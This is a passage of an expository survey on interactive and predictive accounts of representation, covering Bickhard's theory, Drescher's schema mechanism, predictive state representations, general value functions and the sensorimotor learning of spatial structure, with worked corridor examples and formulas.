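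The condition is meant to explain why a failure counts as one for the agent, and not only for a designer or an observer. But it introduces a second standard of truth. According to the show notes for a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021), an anticipated interaction is true if carrying it out helps the organism maintain itself. In the earlier architecture, it was true if the interaction ended as indicated. The two standards can conflict. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that triggers its sugar receptors but does not feed it. Everything the bacterium can register goes as usual, but the swimming does not help it survive. Only the earlier standard guarantees that the agent could detect any error.

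Whether a robot could qualify depends on what we count as the system. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low helps to keep its control program running, and it switches between cleaning and charging as the bacterium switches between swimming and tumbling. But the machine itself is more like the atom, because it can sit in a cupboard for a year without power and then start again. Bickhard holds that living systems consist of processes of self-maintenance, rather than merely depending on them, which would exclude the vacuum cleaner and nearly every other robot. He also thinks people could build machines with interactive representations, so the exclusion applies only to current designs.

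The self-maintenance condition makes little difference to what a robot can find out about its own mistakes. A robot with a removable battery can compare an expected outcome with an actual one just as well as a robot that would fall apart without power. The condition matters more for whether the robot has anything at stake in the result.

### Predictive processing and enactivism

Predictive processing is one of two better-known approaches that overlap with Bickhard's. It is a family of theories on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input using a generative model. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain either revises its estimates or acts to change the input. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, an essay on a philosophy website, describes a conservative reading on which the generative model reproduces the causal structure of the world, like an inner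 mirror. This reading is an encoding account with predictions added. According to the essay, the mirror picture is hard to reconcile with how the brain drives perception and action together. A reading that gives action a larger role is much closer to Bickhard's account.

Even then, the two theories may differ over what the agent anticipates. When a frog is about to strike, a predictive processing theorist might say it predicts the light on its retina, while Bickhard would say it anticipates the course of the strike and the state that follows swallowing. A frog could predict its retinal images perfectly and still starve. A defender of predictive processing can reply that the brain also predicts signals from the stomach and the blood, so hunger would count as a prediction error. The theories then describe the frog in nearly the same way, but the defender has to explain why the frog's brain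 expects to be fed.

Bickhard has another objection, to the Bayesian methods that many of these theories use. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Choe (2022), in *Critique of Bayesianism by Mark Bickhard*, quotes Bickhard's complaint that Bayesian methods reweight a given space of hypotheses but never generate or change it. Bayes' rule supports this complaint, because a hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero after any data that the learner thought possible. In Bickhard's own model of learning, agents construct new ways of interacting by trial and error and discard those that fail. But any procedure for constructing variations also has a limited range. A Bayesian could give some probability to every program that a computer can run, and it is hard to see what a computer-controlled robot could construct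 that this would leave out. Searching such a space is impractical, so Bickhard's objection works better against actual Bayesian models than against the method in principle.

Enactivism, which grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, treats cognition as an activity of living organisms. Bickhard agrees that cognition and life are connected, but he objects to the enactivist definitions of a living system. Maturana and Varela defined it as one that continually produces its own components. Later enactivists required each process in the system to depend on other processes in it. Bickhard argues that both definitions leave out the organism's relation to its surroundings, which sustains it. He acknowledges that the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo wrote in 2005 that organisms must remain open to energy and matter, but he regards this as an addition that does not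 follow from the theory's definitions.

Bickhard and the enactivists disagree more sharply about representation, which many enactivists reject. Bickhard accepts their criticisms of encoding but says these rule out only one kind of representation. Enactivists often describe organisms as "sense-making", meaning sensitive to what is good or bad for them. Bickhard objects that this is an observer's label and does not explain what happens inside the organism. He counts an organism as representing if it relies on something that could turn out to be wrong. An enactivist could accept the processes he describes and still avoid the word. The remaining question would be whether organisms have internal states that indicate actions they are not currently taking, which experiments could test.

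### A policy that never checks

Engineers often train a neural network as a robot's policy and then freeze its weights. Suppose a robot with such a policy uses a camera image to pick up an object and drop it in a bin. The policy's latent state differentiates situations and selects actions, much as states A and B select strategies. On Bickhard's account, closing the hand presupposes that there is something to grasp. If the hand closes on nothing and the robot carries on to the bin, the presupposition was false, but only an outside observer detects the error. The policy therefore does not meet Bickhard's requirement of system-detectable error.

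A policy with frozen weights could still detect an error if it had memory, because it could keep an expected outcome in its latent state and respond when something else happened. Engineers could also add a monitor that compares expected and measured grip force, and the policy and monitor together could then detect the error.

A second attempt at the grasp would not show that the policy had detected its failure, because an ordinary grasp also begins with an empty hand above an object, and the image alone could trigger another attempt. A better test would give the policy the same image after a failed grasp and after a deliberate release. If it behaved differently in the two cases, that would show that it retains information about what it was doing. If the difference also depended on which outcome should have followed, that would be evidence of an anticipation.

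Training complicates matters. Bickhard's slogan is "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned." In the simplest policy-gradient method, a standard way to train a policy by reward, each update changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

R ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)

Here R is the reward that followed action a in situation s, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to that action. The update makes rewarded actions more likely without predicting any outcome, so it seems to be a counterexample to the slogan. Bickhard could reply that taking an action already anticipates its success, as he says of the bacterium's swimming, but that sense of anticipation is so loose that it includes policies that never predict anything.

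Many versions replace the reward R with R − b, where b is the reward that a second network predicted. This compares an outcome with a forecast, but the comparison usually stops after training, when engineers discard the second network. The robot keeps the behavior that past errors shaped, but may have no way to detect new errors.

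## Knowledge stored as predictions about actions

Some researchers have instead built learners whose knowledge consists almost entirely of predictions about actions. *Made-up minds* (Drescher, 1991) describes an early example, the schema mechanism, a program based on Piaget's theory of how infants learn.

### Schemas

The program controls a simulated infant with one hand and a movable gaze in a world of seven by seven squares. The infant has ten actions. It can move its hand or shift its gaze one square in any of four directions, and it can close or open its hand. About 140 on-off sensors, called items, detect such things as where the hand is and whether something is touching its left edge. The program starts with no information about which items are connected with which actions. Ramstad (1993), in *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, rebuilt the program from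 Drescher's descriptions and explained how it works.

A schema consists of a context, an action and a result. For example, if something is touching the left edge of the hand (context) and the infant grasps (action), the infant will be holding something (result). The schema predicts this result but is not an instruction to take the action. A schema's reliability is the probability that the result follows when the infant takes the action in that context.

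Good schemas are hard to find because there are so many possible contexts. A context can require each of 140 items to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁴⁰ (more than 10⁶⁶) contexts. Drescher's method, marginal attribution, avoids searching through them by looking for results first and contexts afterwards.

The program begins with ten bare schemas, each containing an action but no context or result. For each schema, it compares how often each item turns on after the schema's action with how often it turns on after other actions. If the hand ends up holding something after 5% of grasps but hardly ever after other actions, the program creates a schema that predicts holding something after a grasp. This prediction is usually wrong, but it identifies an effect of grasping that a search for reliable rules would miss.

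The program then looks for conditions that make the new schema more reliable. For each item, it compares the schema's success rate when the item was on beforehand with the rate when it was off. Grasping works much more often when something is touching the left edge of the hand, so the program creates a second schema with that item in its context. After that, it collects statistics for the original schema only from cases that the second does not cover, which helps it find other conditions. It can add further items to the context in the same way.

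### Synthetic items

Some schemas stay unreliable because success depends on something the infant cannot currently sense. One of the two objects in its world moves among four squares, staying in each for about 200 time steps on average. Looking towards one of these squares reveals the object only about a quarter of the time. While the infant is looking elsewhere, none of the 140 items indicates whether the object is there. But if looking there has just revealed the object, it will probably do so again soon.

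When the program finds an unreliable schema with this kind of short-term consistency, it creates a new "synthetic item". The item is on when the schema would succeed if the infant tried it. Since no sensor detects this, the program must estimate it. After each attempt, it turns the item on or off according to the outcome. It keeps that setting for as long as the condition has usually lasted and then marks the item "unknown", unless other schemas have provided newer evidence. Synthetic items can also appear in the contexts and results of other schemas.

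Drescher (1987) emphasised in *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* that synthetic items are not just logical combinations of existing elements. He hoped they would explain how an infant comes to recognise that objects persist when out of sight. Synthetic items fit the interactive account well because the program defines each one by an action and its outcome, and can discover that an item was wrong by trying the action. The item is also a learned code for the object's location, since it is on when the object is in a particular square, but the program needs only the action and its outcome to create and correct it.

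### What the simulated infant learned

The first schema Drescher's program created was that grasping closes the hand. It then learned how the hand moves from one position to the next, and 55 of the 80 schemas for how an image moves across the visual field when the gaze shifts. By chaining reliable schemas, it could touch an object it saw and bring an object it was touching into view. It also created synthetic items for objects that could be seen or felt at particular places. Eventually it connected the items for sight with those for touch, predicting that if an object could be felt somewhere, looking there would show it.

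Drescher's thesis and book each report a single run. Ramstad ran his own version twenty times and confirmed many of the simpler results, although his runs found only 41 of the 80 gaze schemas on average. His version chose actions at random and could not carry out chains of schemas as single actions, so he could not test the most interesting results, which concern touching what is seen and connecting sight with touch.

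Both versions ran out of space. Drescher used more than 4,000 processors, and his runs ended when memory was full, at about 3,600 schemas in the thesis and 7,400 in the book. Ramstad planned runs of 10,000 time steps, but eighteen of the twenty ended early because they filled the space he had allowed for schemas or for combinations of items. The program never deletes a schema, and nearly every schema keeps statistics on every item. With 7,400 schemas and 140 items, the program keeps about a million running comparisons to learn about a world with 49 squares and two movable objects.

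### Better rules for hidden conditions

In *Schema Learning* (2004), Holmes and Isbell kept Drescher's basic design but changed several of his rules. They found that his test for new results missed many real effects of actions. They also dropped the requirement that a schema be consistent in the short term before the program creates a synthetic item for it. Their version creates one whenever a schema is unreliable and no available context improves it.

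Holmes and Isbell's most important change was to let other schemas predict whether a synthetic item is on. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a schema which predicts that moving right will cause a bump. This is true only in cell 5, so the agent creates a synthetic item, A, for the condition that makes it true. If the agent bumps into the right wall and then moves left, Drescher's rule could leave A on for some time, because A has usually stayed on for a while. Holmes and Isbell's learner could instead discover that moving left always turns A off.

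The learner also needs to predict when A will turn on. Moving right takes the agent from cell 4 to cell 5, and leaves it in cell 5 if it is already there. The schema "moving right turns A on" therefore holds only in these two cells, and the learner could create a second synthetic item, B, for them. B is on whenever two moves right would end in a bump. Chains of such items can summarise a long history without storing it.

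On flip, a small test problem with hidden conditions, the original rules made wrong predictions 43% of the time and the new rules 2%. The original learner did slightly better with its synthetic items disabled, because it otherwise kept them on for too long. Holmes and Isbell also tested their learner on recordings of Japanese speakers pronouncing vowels. After learning, 1.6% of its predictions were wrong, compared with 30.3% for a rule that always predicts no change. But they had to disable synthetic items to make this task manageable, so the result does not show that the method for hidden conditions scales.

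### Interactions as primitives

A schema still treats actions and sensor readings as separate. Olivier Georgeon and other researchers have built enactive learners whose basic unit is instead a whole interaction, such as "step forward and succeed" or "step forward and bump". *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) describes a learner that chooses an intended interaction at each step, while the environment determines which interaction actually occurs. An agent in cell 1 of the corridor might intend "left without a bump" and get "left with a bump". If the two interactions differ, the attempt has failed, so system-detectable error is built into the format.

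The agent records pairs of consecutive interactions and can join them into longer sequences. When the first part of a recorded sequence occurs, the agent considers carrying out the second part. It scores each proposed interaction by multiplying its fixed value by the probability that it will occur. Hadfi set the values at +10 for a successful step, −1 for a bump and −0.3 for a turn.

Hadfi compared this agent with one that used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, in a maze containing food. With the shortest sequences, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60, while a Q-learning agent that could consider only nearby squares scored about 20. The enactive agent's performance fell as Hadfi allowed longer sequences, which took a long time to carry out and learn and could trap the agent in one part of the maze. The comparison is little evidence of which method learns better,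 because the enactive agent received no reward for food and collected it only because it preferred stepping forward, which happened to suit this maze.

In *Interactivist approach to representation in epigenetic agents*, Stojanov and Kulakov studied whether an agent's surroundings could be distinguished by the interactions possible in them. Their agent, Petitagé, tried to execute a fixed sequence of moves and skipped any forward move blocked by a wall. The completed sequences averaged 19.6 actions in a narrow, corridor-like maze and 26.9 in an open one. They also formed separate groups in the researchers' statistical analysis. But the researchers did the grouping, and Petitagé would have needed its own pattern detector to use the difference.

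An enactive agent's basic interaction is an action paired with an observation. Predictive state representations use the same pairs and have a mathematical theory of how many predictions an agent needs.

### Predictive state representations

A predictive state representation (PSR) describes a system's state with predictions about possible experiments instead of the usual hidden state. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) introduced PSRs for systems with actions and chance. The agent's history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a test t is a possible continuation a₁o₁…aₖoₖ. The test's prediction, p(t | h), is the probability of observing o₁ to oₖ in order if the agent takes actions a₁ to aₖ after h. The agent can make this prediction without carrying out the test.

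Singh, James and Rudary's *Predictive State Representations* (2004) describes the system-dynamics matrix, an infinite table with a row for every history h and a column for every test t, where each entry is p(t | h). The matrix contains everything an observer could learn about the system's behaviour.

The agent does not need to store the whole table, because many columns can be calculated from others. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns such that none is a weighted sum of the rest. If the rank is a finite number k, we can choose k such columns and call their tests the core tests, Q. The prediction for any other test is then

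p(t | h) = p(Q | h)ᵀ mₜ

where p(Q | h) is the list of core predictions and mₜ is a list of weights that stays the same for every history. The core predictions are therefore all the agent needs to remember.

After the agent takes action a and observes o, it updates the prediction for each core test q:

p(q | h,a,o) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

This is the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The numerator is the probability of observing o and then passing test q, and the denominator is the probability of observing o. Both are predictions for tests, so the agent can calculate them from its current core predictions.

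### Size and learnability

The usual alternative is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which assumes a set of hidden states. The agent keeps a probability for each one. Littman and colleagues proved that a linear PSR, which uses weighted sums as above, never needs more core tests than the smallest POMDP has states. A linear PSR can also represent some systems that no finite POMDP can, because its weights, unlike a POMDP's probabilities, can be negative. Singh and colleagues cite an example by Herbert Jaeger with a rank of only 3.

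An example called float/reset shows how predictions can replace hidden states. Five positions lie in a row. The float action moves the system one position left or right at random, staying within the row, and the reset action sends it to the far right. The observation is always 0, except that a reset from the far right gives 1. When the system starts at the far right, a reset is certain to give 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it eventually approaches 0.2. An agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps cannot calculate this probability exactly, because it may not remember every float since the last reset.

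A linear PSR for float/reset needs five core tests, as many as there are positions. But the probabilities of a 1 from an immediate reset and from a reset after one float together contain all the necessary information, because they identify how far along the falling sequence the system is. Updating these two predictions requires a more complicated calculation than a weighted sum.

Such nonlinear PSRs can be much smaller. Singh and colleagues describe a row of k bits in which an agent sees only the leftmost bit and can flip it or rotate the row left or right. A POMDP needs 2ᵏ states and a linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests, but a nonlinear PSR needs only k + 1. For ten bits, that is 11 predictions instead of 1,024. However, a hidden-state model could also be much smaller if it stored one probability for each bit instead of one for each combination of bits.

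Littman and colleagues also hoped that PSRs would be easier to learn, since an agent can carry out a test but cannot observe a hidden state. They left this to later research. In *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset*, James and Singh divided the task into discovering suitable core tests and learning how to update the predictions for those tests. Holmes and Isbell reported that an early PSR method needed between 1 and 10 million time steps and access to the underlying POMDP, while their schema learner needed at most 30,000 steps and no such access. The PSRs were more accurate on three of four test problems, by less than two percentage points each time, and tied on the fourth. This comparison covered only predictions of the next observation, not the longer predictions for which PSRs were designed.

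By 2008, PSR researchers thought exact learning was the wrong goal for complicated systems. Wolfe, James and Singh argued in *Approximate Predictive State Representations* (2008) that it could not scale, and they began a theory of approximate models. Byron Boots, Sajid Siddiqi and Geoffrey Gordon later learned a PSR from a simulated robot's camera images and used it to plan the robot's movements. They used matrix methods to find a small set of combined predictions instead of choosing individual core tests. This removed much of the early difficulty, though the robot's world was still simple.

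### Recovering position in the corridor

In the five-cell corridor, predictions about single moves cannot separate cells 2, 3 and 4. Adding predictions about two moves in the same direction separates all five cells. In the table, L means one move left and LL means two, and R and RR mean the same for moves right. An entry is 1 if the agent would complete all the moves without a bump.

| Cell | L | LL | R | RR |
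|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can keep these entries correct without storing a cell number. Suppose it knows all four entries and moves right without a bump. It can now move left, so the new L is 1. The new LL equals the old L, because the first move left only undoes the move right. The new R equals the old RR. The new RR depends on whether three moves right were possible from the previous cell. They are possible only from cells 1 and 2, which are also the only cells where two moves left would cause a bump, so the new RR is 1 minus the old LL. From cell 2, these rules change 1011 to 1111, the row for cell 3.

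The PSR update also works when the agent's position is uncertain. If all five cells are equally likely, the probability of R is 4/5 and that of RR is 3/5. After one move right without a bump, the new probability of R is (3/5) / (4/5), or 3/4. This is correct because the agent is now equally likely to be in cell 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a move right would succeed in three of them.

A linear PSR needs one more core test. The new RR is 1 minus the old LL, but no weighted sum of the four predictions equals 1 in every cell. Adding LLL solves this because exactly one of LLL and RR is possible in each cell, so their predictions always add up to 1. The linear PSR therefore needs five core tests, as many as the corridor has cells.

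The four entries in the table carry as much information about position as the counting agent's number, so longer-range action possibilities can be equivalent to a position code. The accounts may still differ over how the agent uses this information and what the state is about. An agent that only needs to avoid walls can use L and R directly, while the number is more convenient for an agent that must meet another in cell 4. Suppose the counting agent and the predicting agent are each in cell 4 when someone adds a sixth cell on the right. The counting agent's 4 is still correct as a position counted from the left, but the predicting agent's stored prediction that two moves right would cause a bump is now false.

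Yes-or-no predictions become cumbersome in longer corridors. Each prediction about a straight run of moves divides the corridor at one point, so separating 100 cells takes 99 of them. A single numerical prediction can separate all the cells. If the agent predicts how many moves right it would take to bump, the values in cells 1 to 5 of a five-cell corridor are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. This prediction about action is also a position code, numbered from the right end.

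### General value functions

This question about the number of moves is an example of a general value function, or GVF. An ordinary value function predicts how much reward an agent will receive if it follows a policy. A GVF predicts the total of any chosen signal, over a period that can end when a chosen event occurs:

v(s) = E[C₁ + γ₁C₂ + γ₁γ₂C₃ + … | start in s and follow π]

Here E is the expected value, π is the policy, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the values of the signal at successive steps. Each γ is between 0 and 1 and determines how much the following steps count. In the corridor, π is "always move right" and C is 1 on every step. Setting γ to 1 until the bump and 0 afterwards makes the total equal to the number of moves, including the one that causes the bump.

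Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced general value functions (GVFs) in *Horde* (2011), which describes a system for learning many of them at once on a robot. The paper splits the signal that a GVF predicts into a reward at each step and a reward at the end, which later work usually combines. A separate learner, called a demon, learns each GVF. Some demons predict what would happen under a fixed policy, and others learn a policy that maximises their own signal.

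The demons learn at the same time, even though the robot can follow only one policy. This requires off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy while following another. Let q(s, a) be a demon's prediction for taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. When the robot takes this action, observes signal C and arrives in state s′, the demon calculates an error:

δ = C + γ′ Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

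Here γ′ is the value of γ on arriving in s′. The demon then raises or lowers its prediction in proportion to δ. The sum covers the actions that π would take next, whatever the robot does. For example, suppose the corridor agent moves right from cell 4 to cell 5. The demon for "always move right" has already learned that one more move right would cause a bump, so it can adjust its prediction for cell 4 towards 1 + 1 = 2, even if the agent next moves left.

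On a robot, each demon calculates its predictions from weighted features of the sensor readings, because there are too many possible states to list. The simple rule can then make the weights grow without limit. Horde prevents this with an algorithm called GQ(λ), which uses a second set of weights to correct each update. The computation and memory needed per time step stay constant as the robot gains experience, whereas Drescher's program kept adding schemas.

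Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on a mobile robot with many sensors. The demons learned long-term predictions from the robot's experience, including when it followed policies other than their own. One demon learned to seek light while the robot moved at random. In a related experiment, Joseph Modayil, Adam White and Sutton had a robot learn roughly 2,000 predictions of its sensor readings and other features, over periods from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. A laptop updated all of them more than ten times a second, and most of the learning took less than 30 minutes. These predictions concerned the policy the robot was already following, so the experiment shows that a robot can learn many predictions in real time but does not test off-policy learning.

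Sutton had long argued that an artificial agent should be able to verify its own knowledge. Horde's predictions make this possible in principle, because the robot can follow a demon's policy and compare the result with the prediction. However, people chose the questions the demons answered. Drescher's program found its own questions but ran out of space. Horde handled a much richer stream of data, partly because it did not have to find its questions.

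Horde is also less purely predictive than a PSR, because its demons calculate their predictions from a separate list of sensor features, while in a PSR the predictions are themselves the agent's record of the state. An agent could feed its predictions back in as new features, which would bring it closer to a PSR.

Later researchers have used GVFs to guide behaviour and to improve learning. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used them with prosthetic arms, where predictions about a user's movements can help the controller anticipate which joint the user will want to move next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained a game-playing network called UNREAL to learn extra value functions alongside its main task. One group measured how much the agent could change different parts of the screen. With all its extra tasks, UNREAL learned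 a set of three-dimensional maze games about ten times faster on average than an earlier agent. The extra value functions helped shape the network's latent state during training, but the agent did not need them to choose its actions.

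## Learning space from the effects of movement

Drescher's simulated infant had to learn 80 separate schemas to predict how an image moves across its visual field when its gaze shifts. A person could replace them all with one rule, that every image moves one square in the opposite direction to the gaze. Drescher's program could not represent this rule because it had no concept of space. Several researchers have asked whether an agent could discover space using only its motor commands and the sensations that follow.

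### Sensorimotor contingencies

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) propose that perception is based on rules governing how sensations change when the perceiver moves. They call these rules sensorimotor contingencies. When you turn your eyes, the image on the retina shifts and distorts. When you walk forward it expands, and when you blink it goes blank. Blinking does not affect sounds, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. On this theory, seeing differs from hearing because different rules apply, and perceiving means exploring the world with a practical mastery of those rules.

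O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the control cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but the engineers can press buttons, watch what changes, and gradually work out which lever moves the vessel and which light belongs to which sensor. The brain has the same problem, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from an eye or a finger. Bickhard makes a similar point about the optic nerve, but O'Regan and Noë also suggest how an agent might solve the problem.

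Objects have their own rules for how their images change with movement. The image of a coin becomes an ellipse when the coin tilts, which surprised one patient who had been blind from birth and then gained sight. For O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it could undergo as it or the viewer moved. Like Bickhard, they use the rule that moving the eye along a straight line leaves the brain's signals unchanged, and they point out that this would hold even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve. An agent could therefore use the rule without knowing how its own nerves code the line.

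One objection is that people can see while still, and that a flash of lightning ends before the eye can move. A defender can reply that mastery means knowing what would happen if you moved. This is a good reply, but it requires the brain to store that knowledge. O'Regan and Noë write that "the outside world serves as its own, external, representation", yet they also say that the brain abstracts laws from the possible distortions of a shape. They seem to reject an inner picture of the world but allow some other internal states that are about it.

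Others doubt that the theory explains conscious experience, since a robot could master the rules for its camera without obviously experiencing anything. But Blackmore (2001), in *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, called it the best attempt yet to explain visual consciousness without an inner theatre, and proposed experiments to test it. The engineers' problem does not depend on this dispute, because an agent could work out how its signals relate to space whether or not doing so gives it experiences.

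### Changes that an agent can cancel

In 1895, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested how we could learn about space from the effects of our movements. Suppose a red ball rolls one metre away from you. Its image shrinks, but you can restore the original image by walking one metre after it. If the ball turns blue instead, no movement of yours will make it look red again. Poincaré called the changes that our own movements can cancel "compensable", and thought that we get the idea of space from them. The same step cancels the same displacement whether the object is a ball or a chair, so an agent could learn about displacements without first learning about objects.

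Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this idea into a method for counting the dimensions of the movements that can be cancelled. Suppose the agent's sensory input S depends on its motor command M and the state of the environment E, so that S = φ(M, E). For small changes,

dS = A dM + B dE

where the matrices A and B describe how sensitive the input is to movement and to the environment. The method uses four numbers:

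- p is the number of independent ways the input can change when only the agent moves.
- e is the number when only the environment changes.
- b is the number when both change.
- d is the number of independent changes that the agent can cancel.

The agent can cancel a change from the environment if one of its own movements could have produced the same change, because the reverse movement then undoes it. So d is the dimension of the overlap between the changes that movement can cause and those that the environment can cause. Adding p and e counts this overlap twice, while b counts it once. It follows that

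d = p + e − b

The agent can estimate all three numbers on the right from its own signals. It must first set aside signals about its body, such as joint angles, since the environment does not affect them. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* for a later version of the program explains that the agent can identify these signals by holding its motor command fixed and finding which inputs never change.

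For example, suppose an eye slides along a rail and faces a lamp, which can also slide and can change in brightness. The eye's movement changes the input in one way, so p = 1, and the lamp can change it in two, so e = 2. The input depends only on the lamp's brightness and its distance from the eye, so b is also 2. This gives d = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, which matches the single dimension of the rail. If the agent can also widen and narrow its pupil, p rises to 2 and so does d. The agent can now cancel a change in brightness, so d counts brightness as well as position.

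The 2003 simulations used three organisms with these complications. The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms* describes the simplest as an arm with four joints and two eyes, facing three lamps. Each eye has three coordinates for position and three for orientation, so p should be 12, and the lamps' positions give e = 9. Moving the eyes and lamps together as one rigid block doesn't change what the eyes receive. There are six independent ways to do this, three by translation and three by rotation, so b should be 21 − 6 = 15 and d should be 6. The second, larger organism has four eyes, whose pupils adjust by reflex, and faces five lamps of varying brightness. The third can control its pupils, which should raise d from 6 to 7.

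These counts are easier to derive than to measure. One run of the Neurorobotics Project's version gave 10 + 5 − 11 = 4 for the simplest organism, instead of 6. The method requires deciding which tiny variations in the input count as zero, and the original researchers later said their first technique needed unrealistic accuracy.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues reported better measurements from a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, surrounded by nine lights. A random matrix mixed its 90 sensory signals into 300 inputs, and another connected 300 motor outputs to its 16 controls, so the algorithm faced much the same problem as the engineers. It found p = 14 rather than 16, because the pupil and eyelid of each eye had the same effect, which was only to change the amount of light.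 The nine lights, each moving in three dimensions, gave e = 27, and b was 35. Therefore d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

The algorithm also found motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands moved its parts without coordination. This matters because the rat could use these commands, while the number 6 would mean nothing to it. The algorithm could not yet separate straight movements from rotations.

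Philipona and colleagues also proved that the only part of the sensorimotor law independent of the sensory code is the set of transformations that leave the input unchanged. For instance, different light sensors may give different readings of a single lamp, but each gives equal readings at equal distances from it. This result gives the interactive account some support because it shows what an agent can learn without knowing what its signals stand for, though what it learns still corresponds to the structure of space.

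### Space depends on what the agent can do

Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, simulated an agent with a small movable retina inside a fixed body. The agent scanned a field of lights, jumped to a new place and scanned again. It then matched each retinal position before the jump with the position that gave the same light readings afterwards. The list of matches was the same for a given jump even when the researchers replaced all the lights, so it described the jump and not the scene. When the scene also changed shape, the agent found less than 3% as many matches, so it could distinguish a displacement from a deformation.

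This agent's retina could not rotate, so the agent would treat position, but not orientation, as spatial. Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent whose world contains only sounds. It could learn "displacements" in pitch with the same structure as displacements in space. They conclude that our idea of space does not require physical space to exist, only the right pattern of changes that we can cancel. The simulations support their claim about what an agent needs to form the idea, but do not settle whether physical space exists, because the simulated agents worked equally well with lights that did have positions.

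### Spatial structure from prediction

The matching procedure was designed to find displacements. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) instead tested whether a neural network would learn the structure of space if trained only to predict sensations. They simulated two agents. One was a three-jointed arm that carried a camera around a room of random objects. The camera moved in a horizontal plane without rotating, and each image consisted of 768 numbers. The other agent moved a sensor over a small grid whose opposite edges were connected.

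The network's encoder turned each setting of the motors, m, into a latent state, h, of three numbers. Its predictor used the present sensation and the latent states for the present and next motor settings to predict the next sensation. Training reduced the average squared error of this prediction. Position was not part of the training task, and the predictor received information about the motors only through h.

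The researchers compared three kinds of exploration, running each 50 times on each agent:

| When the environment moved | What the latent state captured on the grid |
|---|---|
| While the sensor moved | No consistent spatial structure |
| Never | Which positions are close together |
| Only between pairs of readings | Which positions are close together, and their relative distances |

When the environment moved during a step, the network could not predict the next sensation, because the same motor change could lead to almost any sensation. A stationary environment made prediction possible and favoured giving the same latent state h to motor settings that put the sensor in the same place, since these always produced the same sensation. But it did little to make the network represent equal movements as equal. When the environment moved between steps, different pairs of motor settings could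 produce the same change in sensation, as long as they moved the sensor the same distance in the same direction. The network could then predict more efficiently by giving equal movements equal differences in h.

The arm gave similar results, with two exceptions. Even when the room moved during each step, the latent state captured some spatial structure, because the walls limited what the camera could see from each position. When the room never moved, different places sometimes looked so alike that the network gave them similar latent states. Moving the room between steps removed this ambiguity.

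Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz measured distances only after fitting the best linear map from the latent state h to the sensor's true position, so h could be a stretched or slanted version of the real layout. It also tracked only the sensor's position relative to the agent's base, not the positions of objects in the room. Still, as in the corridor, learning to anticipate the results of movement produced something very like a code for position.

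### Representations that transform as the world does

In the best case above, moving the sensor by a certain amount always changed the latent state by the same amount. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) use group theory to describe this property more generally. A group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to a single transformation in the set, one transformation changes nothing, and every transformation can be undone by one in the set. For example, the possible moves of an object on a grid whose opposite edges are joined form a group.

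Let w be a state of the world, f(w) the agent's representation of it, and g a transformation. The definition requires that

f(g·w) = g·f(w)

On the left, g changes the world and the agent then represents the result. On the right, the agent represents the original world and then makes the corresponding change to its representation. Both give the same representation, a property called equivariance. The definition also requires the representation to be disentangled, which means that if the transformations divide into independent groups, each group must change only its own part of the representation. For example, *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) describes a world where one group changes an object's position and another changes its size.

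Suppose an object moves on a grid of three columns and three rows, both numbered from 0 to 2. Moving right from column 2 leads to column 0, and moving up from row 2 leads to row 0. The nine possible combined moves form a group. An agent can represent column x and row y as two clock hands, each with three possible angles:

f(x, y) = (120°x, 120°y)

Moving right turns only the first hand, by 120°, and moving up turns only the second, by the same amount. If the object is at (2, 1), the hands are at 240° and 120°. A move right takes the object to (0, 1) and turns the first hand to 360°, which is the same as 0°. The representation therefore changes as the world does, even when the object wraps around the edge.

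An agent could also give the nine squares arbitrary numbers. This code would carry just as much information (log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits) and would even be equivariant, because each move corresponds to some shuffle of the nine numbers. Equivariance alone is therefore a weak requirement for any code that keeps all the states distinct. The arbitrary numbers fail because they have no separate parts for columns and rows.

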